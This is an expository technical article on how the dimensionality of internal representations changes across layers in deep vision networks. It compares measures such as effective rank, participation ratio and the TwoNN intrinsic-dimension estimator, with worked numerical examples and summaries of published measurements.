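# How the dimensionality of internal representations changes across depth in deep vision networks

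## What it means for a layer to use many or few dimensions

A deep vision network turns an image into an output, often the name of the object in the picture, through a series of layers. The image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last list is the output. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. They form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per number, so each image corresponds to one point in that layer's space.

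A layer's dimensionality is the number of independent ways its activations vary. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers could vary in 4,096 independent ways, but real activations vary in far fewer. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured a range of image classifiers and found that the dimensionality of a layer was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of values it produced. Dimensionality also changes from a network's input to its output, and researchers disagree about how.

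### Layers, neurons and channels

The smallest part of a layer is the neuron, or unit, which produces one number. It multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights adjusted during training and adds up the results. In most convolutional networks, it then replaces a negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU. The classifier studied in Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each. One neuron might respond to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line.

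Convolutional networks apply the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the resulting activations as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the detector. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, and all the cells that share a detector make up a channel.

VGG networks are the plain version of this design, with convolutional layers in sequence, pooling layers in between that shrink the grid of positions, and a few ordinary layers at the end. In the VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues studied, the width is 150,528 at the input image, 802,816 at the first pooling layer, 25,088 at the fifth pooling layer, and 4,096 at each of the two layers before the output. A layer's width is its number of axes, so its activations cannot occupy more dimensions than that.

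A layer's width can mean its number of units or its number of channels, depending on what a study measures. Ansuini and colleagues kept every unit of a layer. Others keep one number per channel. For example, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, summed each channel over all positions before they counted dimensions. The two widths can change in opposite directions with depth. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes a small standard network, ResNet-20, whose three stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels. The grid starts at 32 by 32 positions and halves on each side at the second and third stages, so the number of units falls from 16,384 to 8,192 to 4,096 even though the number of channels doubles at each stage. Because width limits the dimension count, the maximum possible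 count in this network rises with depth if a study measures channels and falls if it measures units. This alone could tilt a depth profile, the curve of a dimension count against layer position.

ResNets, or residual networks, add skip connections to the convolutional design. A skip connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)$$

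The block $f$ only has to compute a correction to $x_k$. Any variation in $x_k$ passes to the next block unless the correction cancels it.

Vision transformers, the second family, also have skip connections, but their activations don't form a cube. They cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, called a token. Each block then mixes information between the tokens. Many of these models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final value serves as a summary of the whole image. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized transformer as its example. A layer in that model holds 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token) of 768 numbers each, or 197,376 numbers in all. This width stays the same from block to block, so if dimensionality changes with depth in such a model, the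 cause cannot be a change in the maximum number of dimensions available.

Skip connections seem to have a considerable effect on how many dimensions a layer uses. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) compares small vision transformers with and without them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In nine-block models without skip connections, effective rank (a measure of dimensionality) fell from about 39.7 at the first block to 11.3 at the layer where it was lowest. It stayed substantially higher in models with skip connections. In two of the eight nine-block runs without them, the representations shrank to roughly one dimension and the model classified no better than chance.

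### A layer with three neurons

A layer with three neurons is enough to show what the counts refer to. Suppose neurons A, B and C have activations (4, 3, 5) for a photograph. If we edit the photograph and run it through the network again, the activation change is the new vector minus the old one. The table shows three ways the layer might respond to three different edits.

| How the layer responds | First edit | Second edit | Third edit |
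|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron moves | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| One direction, all neurons move | (2, 1, −1) | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | (−2, −1, 1) |
| All three dimensions | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |

In the first row only A responds. In the second row all three neurons respond, but always in the same proportion, so every change is a multiple of (2, 1, −1) and one number is enough to describe it. That fixed weighted combination of neurons is called a direction. The changes in both rows are one-dimensional, and the only difference is that the first row's direction lies along the axis of neuron A. In the third row the proportions vary and no plane contains all three changes, so describing each one takes three numbers.

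A neuron is thus a special case of a direction, with a single non-zero weight. A channel is another, with equal weight on every neuron in the channel, as in the formula for a channel's mean activation in *Learned Features*. In general, a direction can have any weights, including negative ones.

The number of neurons that move is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions the changes have. Changes can also move only one neuron each and together fill all three dimensions, as (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) do. Dimension is a property of a collection of changes, since a single change always lies along a line.

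Real activations often follow curves, and the dimensions of a curve can be counted in two ways. For example, if someone rotates a picture through a full circle in small steps, the activations should trace a closed loop. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, with 360 rotations of one handwritten character and three pretrained networks. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), a review about brains that applies equally well to layers, distinguishes the two counts. The loop's intrinsic dimension is one, because one angle locates any point on it. Its linear dimension, which the review calls the embedding dimension, is the number of straight axes needed to contain it. A flat loop needs two, and a warped loop needs three or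 more.

A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a patch of fur. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, a claim they called deliberately speculative. They found edge and curve detectors in early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. A single neuron often represented a feature well enough, but one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions also often look meaningful, though less often than single neurons do. Single neurons are therefore somewhat more likely than random directions to correspond to features, but a feature need not correspond to a single neuron.

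### The common summary

This research is often summarized as showing that activation changes spread over many directions in early and middle layers and over only a few in late layers. The main support comes from measurements of intrinsic dimension. Ansuini and colleagues found that it rose over the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output in nearly all of the convolutional networks they tried. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same rise and fall in two networks given small images. *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (2017) reported a decline through the last group of convolutional layers and the layers after it, for photographs of Persian cats, container ships and volcanoes.

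Other measurements conflict with this summary. *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence* (2022) describes a 56-layer ResNet in which a linear count of dimensions grew with depth until it dropped just before the final classification layer. Melander and colleagues averaged the activations of a ResNet-50 over the images of each class and found that the linear dimension of these averages grew through the network. Ansuini and colleagues had already noted that linear estimates do not reproduce the rise and fall they found. So the summary describes at most one kind of dimension, and it needs testing.

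Another problem is that the summary describes what happens when an image changes, whereas the studies behind it compared the activations of many different photographs. These are different sets of vectors, and one can use many dimensions where the other uses few.

The number of dimensions a layer uses affects how well someone can control the network by editing one neuron or one feature. If a change in the image shifts the layer's activations along a single direction, one well-chosen edit can reproduce or undo that shift, but if the shift spans many directions, any single edit captures only part of it.

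### Three questions about the same layer

To see how much the three-neuron layer's activations vary across images, one would run a thousand photographs through it and look at the shape of the cloud of points. That shape depends on the photographs. For their depth profiles across standard networks, Ansuini and colleagues used 500 images from one category at a time and averaged over seven categories. For a closer look at the last hidden layer, they drew about 2,000 images from all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single-category cloud contains only differences within the category, such as those between one dog and another, while the mixed cloud also contains differences between categories, such as dogs and ships.

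How a layer's activations vary across images is separate from how they respond when one image changes. The thousand photographs could fill all three dimensions of the small layer even if recolouring any one of them moved the activations only along (2, 1, −1). *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) compares the two kinds of variation in video models. For each layer, it divides the shift that follows a change of hue by the typical distance between unrelated videos. In one large model, V-JEPA2-G, this ratio fell from about 57% at the first layer to 8% at the last. The ratio measures size, not the number of dimensions, and it can fall either because the shift shrinks or because unrelated videos move apart. It does show that variation across inputs and response to an edit need not change in proportion from layer to layer.

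Training appears to affect how much the response to colour and texture fades with depth. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) examines which images are nearest neighbours in each layer. In the early layers of all the models, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a low-level property with it, such as a warm or cool colour balance. That share fell sharply in the late layers of two supervised classifiers, but DINOv2 and iGPT, which were trained without class labels, stayed strongly sensitive to such properties until late in the network. This is indirect evidence about edits, because it comes from comparing different images rather than an image and its edited copy, but it is a reason to doubt that one depth profile will fit every network.

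Only some changes in a layer's response may affect the network's output. Suppose the output is a score equal to A + B. The change (1, 1, 0) raises the score by two, while the equally long change (1, −1, 0) leaves it the same. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a possible example in monkeys, where motor cortex activity during preparation for a movement lies in directions perpendicular to the activity during the movement itself, perhaps so that preparing does not trigger the movement. They add that there is still no direct evidence that the brain reads out its activity in this way.

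Bond and colleagues measured this effect in artificial networks by taking the derivatives of the output with respect to a layer's activations and ranking directions by how strongly the output responds to them. For a late layer of DINOv2, with the final class token as the output, the top 20 directions accounted for 33.4% of the total sensitivity. For a single late layer feeding a model that estimates depth maps, the top 20 accounted for 96.6%. When the output is a camera position and angle, which takes nine numbers, at most nine directions can affect it to a first approximation, whatever the width of the layer. How many dimensions a layer uses in this sense depends on the output as much as on the layer. Bond and colleagues note that the method holds only for very small changes to the activations.

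Melander and colleagues worked with contributions instead. A neuron's contribution combines how strongly it responds to the image with how that response affects the output. A highly active neuron can have a negative contribution if it lowers the output score. In ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer, yet when averaged by class they had more dimensions. Both findings can hold, as the earlier example of (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) shows. If each class depends on a few channels, and different classes depend on different ones, the whole set can still fill many dimensions.

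A more direct test is patching, which replaces part of a layer's activations with values from another image and checks how the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts objects. One image contained a rectangle and two squares, and a copy contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image's run into the copy's, at two layers in the middle of the network, raised the count from one to two. Since both images contained the rectangle, its token must have picked up information about its surroundings that the output depends on. It held only part of that information, because this patch never restored the count to three. The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) patches image classifiers layer by layer to find the depth after which removing a visual cue no longer undoes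 its effect on the answer.

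## Ways of counting dimensions, with a worked example

Every linear measure of dimension summarizes a single list of numbers, the layer's spectrum. Two papers can report different values for the same measure on the same activations because they computed the spectrum differently or put different numbers into the formula.

### From activations to a spectrum

To obtain a spectrum, a researcher runs $N$ images through the network and writes the layer's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per unit. The next step is to subtract each column's mean and form the covariance matrix

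$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\,(X-\bar X)^\top (X-\bar X),$$

where every row of $\bar X$ is the average activation vector. Each entry of $C$ gives the extent to which two units vary together. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. To study activation changes, one fills the rows of $X$ with differences between activation vectors and proceeds in the same way.

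The researcher must decide how to handle positions in the image. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, studied a small vision transformer and gave every token of every image its own row in the data matrix. Their 1,000 images of 197 tokens each produced a matrix with 197,000 rows and 384 columns. Its spectrum has at most 384 eigenvalues and mixes differences between images with differences between patches of the same image. Ansuini and colleagues gave every unit its own column, but their 500 images can produce at most 499 non-zero eigenvalues, however wide the layer. Another option is to keep only one number per channel, which discards all information about where in the image something is.

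Subtracting the mean is also optional. Without it, the spectrum depends on how far the mean activation vector is from zero as well as how much the activations vary. ReLU leaves no negative activations, so the mean is usually well away from zero and adds one large eigenvalue unrelated to differences between images. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) define the dimension both with and without this step in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. They also warn against confusing it with another kind of centring, which subtracts each row's average over neurons from that row and generally gives a different dimension.

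### Different counts for the same spectrum

Suppose a layer has five non-zero eigenvalues: 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total variance is 8, and half of it lies along one direction.

The effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

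The shares here are one half for one direction and one eighth for each of the other four. The entropy is $\tfrac12\ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 8 = \ln 4$, so the effective rank is exactly 4. Del Giudice (2020) explains effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance, so by this measure the five unequal directions count as four equal ones.

The definition comes from signal processing. In their 2007 paper *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of matrix rank that changes smoothly, because ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers and standard optimization methods can't minimize it. They define effective rank for any matrix and compute the shares from its singular values, so the definition allows either the centred data matrix or the covariance matrix. The singular values of the centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots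 of the covariance eigenvalues, so here they are in the proportions 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The shares are one third for the first and one sixth for each of the other four, and the effective rank is 4.8. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the eigenvalues themselves, which gives 4.0 again. The paper's informal example, a two-dimensional Gaussian with strongly correlated components, uses the covariance matrix, and Kapil and Upla's formula also uses eigenvalues.

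The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which here is $64/20 = 3.2$. Squaring gives large eigenvalues more influence, so the participation ratio can never exceed the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the participation ratio is $k$, the $k$ largest eigenvalues typically hold 70–80% of the variance. In this example the three largest hold 75%. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, applies the same formula to the singular values of the centred data, which gives $36/8 = 4.5$.

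The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so here it is $8/4 = 2$. Hadfield computes it from the data matrix, as the sum of the squared singular values over the largest squared singular value, which gives the same value. Kapil and Upla apply that formula to the covariance matrix, which squares the eigenvalues and gives $20/16 = 1.25$.

Another common method counts how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance, often 90%. The running totals in the example are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so the count at 90% is 5. With a threshold of 80%, which Jazayeri and Ostojic describe as common in neuroscience, it would be 4. Ansuini and colleagues used 90% but first rescaled every unit to the same variance, so that strongly varying units did not dominate. They report that the unscaled covariance gave qualitatively similar results.

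Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest one. This threshold is meant to exclude values that are non-zero only because of rounding error. All five directions in the example pass, so the numerical rank is 5. The cr-nimble documentation page *cr.nimble.effective_rank* describes a function that computes numerical rank, although the function's name suggests the entropy measure.

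Real spectra rarely stop after a few large values. In the networks that Ansuini and colleagues examined, the eigenvalues declined smoothly, with no clear gap between large and small ones. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding to the example a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 each, which together make up one ninth of the new total.

| Measure | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | With 100 extra eigenvalues of 0.01 |
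|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 4.8 | 61.9 |
| Participation ratio, from eigenvalues | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Participation ratio, from singular values | 4.5 | 28.4 |
| Stable rank, from the data matrix | 2 | 2.25 |
| Stable rank, from the covariance matrix | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 5 | 15 |
| Numerical rank | 5 | 105 |

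The two versions of effective rank are close for the short spectrum but differ by more than a factor of seven once the tail is added. Taking square roots makes small eigenvalues larger relative to big ones, so the singular-value version depends heavily on the tail.

Two measures can even move in opposite directions. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 4 to 6 as the tail appears, the effective rank from eigenvalues rises from 4.0 to 6.3, but the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 3.0. A depth profile could therefore rise or fall depending on the formula.

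### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

None of these counts can detect that activations lie on a curve. For points spread evenly around a flat ring, the effective rank is 2, although the ring is one-dimensional. Most of the evidence for the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension comes from an estimator called TwoNN. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimator, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

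Let these distances be $r_1$ and $r_2$, and suppose the points lie on a $d$-dimensional surface. A ball of radius $r$ on the surface has a volume proportional to $r^d$. The ball out to the first neighbour therefore has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$. If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, these two volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. Their ratio is

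$$R = \frac{r_2^d - r_1^d}{r_1^d} = \mu^d - 1, \qquad \mu = \frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

The density affects both volumes equally and cancels out. For two independent quantities with the same exponential distribution, the probability that the ratio exceeds $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. Substituting $\mu^d - 1$ for $t$ gives the probability that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds any chosen value $\mu$:

$$P\Big(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\Big) = \mu^{-d}.$$

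The second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a plane, and about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The closer the ratios of these two distances are to 1, the higher the dimension.

Ansuini and colleagues write this as a likelihood, which is largest at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose four images each have their nearest neighbour at distance 10 and their second nearest at 11, 12, 15 and 20. The ratios are 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, their natural logarithms add up to 1.376, and the estimated dimension is $4/1.376 \approx 2.9$.

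Facco and colleagues instead estimated $d$ by fitting a straight line through the origin to $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of points with a ratio no larger than $\mu$. The slope is the estimate of $d$. For the four images, this gives 3.5 after leaving out the largest ratio, where $F=1$ and the logarithm is infinite. The gap between 2.9 and 3.5 shows that four points are too few for a reliable estimate.

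With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values, they got only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the fitted line. Discarding the 10% of points with the highest ratios raised that estimate to 22.16, while the cube's changed only slightly, to 13.91. They adopted this trimming as standard.

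TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions. Its derivation assumes that the density is constant out to the second neighbour, but in high dimensions neighbours are far away. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a million times as many when $d$ is 20. Ansuini and colleagues state that the estimates are close to the truth below about 20 and moderately too low above that, especially when the density is uneven. They therefore treat any value above 20 as a lower bound. The peaks of their depth profiles lie well above 20, so the true peaks may be higher. The estimator uses only distances, so a wide layer is not a problem by itself. Tests on artificial data placed in a 100,000-dimensional space showed no significant loss of accuracy.

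TwoNN and the linear counts differ partly because TwoNN measures local structure and the linear counts measure global structure. In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gives 1.94 and the participation ratio of the singular values is 1.51, although he gives an approximate argument that TwoNN should return roughly a participation ratio for a Gaussian cloud. Close up, the points spread in both directions, but one direction has more variance overall. Similarly, a Gaussian cloud with covariance eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a participation ratio of 3.2 however many points one draws, while TwoNN approaches 5 as the number grows.

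Real activations can show a gap in the other direction. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 linear components to reach 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave about 18. To check whether the estimator was at fault, they ran TwoNN on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations and got a value about a hundred times higher. So the low estimate for the real layer reflects structure that the covariance doesn't capture, which they attribute to curvature.

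### How activation changes relate to activations

If an activation change is the difference between two unrelated photographs, its spectrum contains nothing new. For two activation vectors $a$ and $a'$, the covariance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a'-a) = C + C' - K - K^\top,$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are the covariances of the two vectors and $K$ is the covariance between them. If someone draws both images at random from the same collection, $C' = C$ and $K = 0$, so the result is $2C$. Every eigenvalue doubles. All the linear measures above depend only on the proportions between eigenvalues, so they stay the same: the spectrum 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 still has an effective rank of 4.0.

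An image and its edited copy are strongly related, so $K$ is large and most of the variance cancels. Whatever remains can have a completely different spectrum from $C$. For very small edits, the Jacobian $J$ of the layer determines it. A small input change $\varepsilon$ moves the activations by approximately $J\varepsilon$, so if the input changes have covariance $C_{\text{in}}$, the activation changes have covariance

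$$J\,C_{\text{in}}\,J^\top.$$

In a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs, this is exact as long as the edit doesn't turn any neuron on or off.

The measured dimension of activation changes depends on the edits as well as on the layer. In the three-neuron layer, suppose one unit of brightness moves the activations by (2, 1, −1) and one unit of hue moves them by (0, 1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 6 and 2. Varying brightness alone gives one dimension. If brightness and hue vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 6 and 2 and the participation ratio is 1.6. If the hue variance rises to 3, both eigenvalues are 6 and the participation ratio is 2. The network is the same in all three cases, so studies that compare layers need to apply the same edits throughout.

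When one fixed edit, such as the same shift in hue, is applied to many images, the participation ratio can depend heavily on whether the mean activation change is subtracted. Each activation change is a shift common to all the images plus some scatter. Suppose the common shift is (2, 1, −1) and the scatter has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. If the mean is not subtracted, the eigenvalues are 6.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the participation ratio is 1.07. Subtracting the mean removes the common shift, leaving three eigenvalues of 0.1 and a participation ratio of 3. The first ratio is low because the edit has nearly the same effect on every image, while the second reflects only the small differences between images. The first is more useful to someone who wants to undo the edit by moving activations along one direction.

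### Why many images can fill more dimensions than one

Editing a single image may change its representation along only a few directions, while the changes collected across many images span a large number of them, because the Jacobian differs from image to image.

Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, derives a formula for this effect. The paper is about recordings from the visual cortex, where the groups are responses to different stimuli, but the algebra applies equally to groups of activation changes from different images. Suppose $K$ images each produce changes with the same total variance, a mean of zero and a participation ratio of $r$. Let $\sigma$ be the overlap between the covariances of any two images, from 0 if they share no directions to 1 if they are identical. Pooling the changes gives

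$$\text{PR}_{\text{pooled}} = r\,\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\sigma}.$$

If every image responds along a single direction ($r=1$), the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two images' directions. A hundred images with perpendicular directions give a pooled participation ratio of 100, and a hundred with the same direction give 1. If every pair of directions is about 72 degrees apart, the overlap is about 0.1 and the pooled value is 9.2. Adding more images with the same overlap would not raise it above 10. At this overlap, one direction is still enough to undo the change in any one image, but that direction differs from image to image.

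The formula assumes that every pair overlaps equally, which is a strong simplification. Amin used it to predict whether adding whole stimulus groups would make dimension grow faster or slower than adding random samples. Of the 16 mouse populations where growth was slower, the formula identified only 2, while a version that kept the individual overlaps identified 14.

In a layer that separates categories well, the pooled activations may have a higher or lower dimension than the activations from a single category, depending on the directions in which the category averages differ. Suppose the variation within each category has the spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the differences between category averages add a variance of 3 along one direction. If that direction already has the most variance, the first eigenvalue becomes 7 and the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.3. If it is one of the other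 four directions, the spectrum becomes 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and the ratio rises to 3.5.

### Too few images

The participation ratio is too low when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues show that for $P$ images and $Q$ recorded neurons, the usual estimate follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

With a true value of 50, 200 images and 100 neurons, the measured value would be about 29. In an artificial network one can record every neuron, so only the number of images matters. For that case Amin gives a similar formula, derived for Gaussian samples, $\text{PR}_{\text{true}}(N-1)/(\text{PR}_{\text{true}}+N)$. It produces the following values:

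| True participation ratio | 100 images | 500 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 33.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| 300 | 74.3 | 187.1 | 283.0 |

A small sample lowers high dimension estimates much more than low ones, which flattens the depth profile. With 100 images, a layer whose true dimension is thirty times that of another appears to have only about eight times as many dimensions. The order of the layers stays the same in this idealized case, but the height of a peak is unreliable.

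The bias comes from comparing images with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio is, in effect, the average squared similarity between the activation vectors of pairs of images. This average includes each image paired with itself, and those pairs are always highly similar. In a small sample, they make up a large share of the total and inflate the denominator. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over different images, and over different neurons where the recording is incomplete. On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

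They also tested the correction on the language model Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low but kept the overall shape of the depth profile. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. This suggests that a broad rise or fall measured with few images can be real, though one language model is weak evidence about vision networks.

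### The distance scale

Intrinsic dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Facco and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 points on a flat plane, to which they added slight noise in 20 directions. In samples of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise to be negligible, and TwoNN gave an estimate of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. For handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 dimensions with 300 to 500 images, while using all 1,032 images gave an overestimate. Ansuini and colleagues ran the same check on their networks.

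Curvature sets an upper limit on the scale. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a workable range of distances, larger than the noise but too small for the surface's curvature to matter. Within this range, the covariance of a point's neighbourhood has a gap in its spectrum after the first $d$ eigenvalues. If the noise is too strong or the surface too curved, there may be no such range.

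Many studies set the scale by choosing how many neighbours to use. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) uses an older maximum-likelihood estimator, which computes a dimension at each point from its $K$ nearest neighbours and then averages over points:

$$\hat m_K = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\ln\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

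Here $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour. A small $K$ measures local structure, and a larger $K$ measures more global structure. With $K=2$, the estimator uses the same ratios as TwoNN but averages them differently. For the four images above it gives 5.0, compared with 2.9 from the TwoNN likelihood, because the image with the smallest ratio dominates the average.

Noise is a problem even for estimators that use only close neighbours. In a test on artificial data with added noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the local dimension. Their alternative, a corrected participation ratio for the points inside a small ball, recovered the true value as they shrank the ball. It needs at least four points in each ball and takes more computation than TwoNN.

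Distances between activations also change with depth, so a fixed number of neighbours corresponds to a different scale in each layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that in language models, distances to near neighbours grew through the layers. At least in early layers, the distances to the 1st, 2nd, 32nd and 64th neighbours all grew by about the same amount, which made them proportionally more alike. This can change a dimension estimate considerably. Hadfield gives the quick formula $\ln 2/\ln\mu$, where $\mu$ is a typical ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's. Neighbours at distances 1 and 1.2 give a dimension of 3.8, but adding 4 to both distances raises it to 17.7.

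Such a rise may be correct, because small independent variations in many directions would also push points apart in this way, and at that scale they are real dimensions. Distinguishing them from an error requires estimates at several scales in every layer. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) presents Gride, which extends TwoNN by using ratios of distances to farther neighbours. Gride is less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with distance without discarding any data.

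## Measurements of intrinsic dimension across layers

The rise-and-fall depth profile comes from a 2019 paper by Ansuini and colleagues. They studied 14 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012), eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. In each network, they recorded activations at the pooling layers or after the residual blocks, and at the layers just before the output, then estimated their intrinsic dimension with TwoNN.

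The seven categories were the largest in ImageNet, and each was analysed separately using 500 images. Five are dog breeds, and the other two are koalas and butterflies, so the profile mostly shows how the differences between dogs of the same breed change with depth.

In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of about 100 to 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is the input and 1 is the output. It then fell, often to around ten at the output. The curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, although the networks range from 11 to 152 layers.

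AlexNet had a weaker rise. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) repeated this measurement in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* and closely reproduced the 2019 curve. Their median estimates were 29.7 at the input; 69.1, 65.3 and 38.6 at the three pooling layers; and 28.0, 21.7 and 17.2 at the last three layers. All but the output value are above 20, so they are lower bounds.

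For the last hidden layer, Ansuini and colleagues mixed images from all the ImageNet categories, and their estimates of intrinsic dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer mistakes on new images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category is not among the network's top five predictions, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets.

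That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 14 networks belong to only three families. Ansuini and colleagues also trained one VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and found no correlation between dimension and accuracy (r = −0.003). They point out that accuracy hardly varied between these runs, so there was little variation to predict. Still, it is unclear whether a low dimension helps a network classify or only accompanies better designs.

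### Trained and untrained networks

In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated intrinsic dimension was nearly constant across layers. Ansuini and colleagues explain that the layers of this untrained network act roughly like rotations, which preserve the low dimension of the input. Training raised the estimate in the intermediate layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. Layer width doesn't account for the whole rise, because the estimate in the trained network kept growing after the layers began to narrow.

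In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2019, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues tested smaller networks with other estimators. They trained a plain convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 91.0% and 87.6% respectively.

One of their estimators was local and used the distribution of distances to nearest neighbours. The other, more global estimator linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along the resulting graph, and estimated the dimension as that of a sphere whose points have a similar distribution of distances. Applied to one class of images at a time, both estimators showed the dimension rising in the early layers and falling in the later ones. ReLU multiplied the dimension by 1.16 ± 0.19 on average, while the compression came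 mainly from the weighted sums before it.

The width also increased at the first layer of both networks, from 784 to 25,088 in one and from 3,072 to 16,384 in the other. Some of the initial expansion in intrinsic dimension could therefore depend on the added width, although the layers after that only got narrower.

The untrained networks did not have flat profiles in this study. In the untrained ResNet, the local dimension increased almost all the way to the output. Training raised it slightly in early layers and lowered it substantially in late ones. Training also raised the global estimate for the same ResNet at every layer, but that estimate still rose and then fell with depth. So an early rise doesn't always require training. The late fall in local dimension is more strongly linked to training, since it appeared in both studies.

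### How high the peak is

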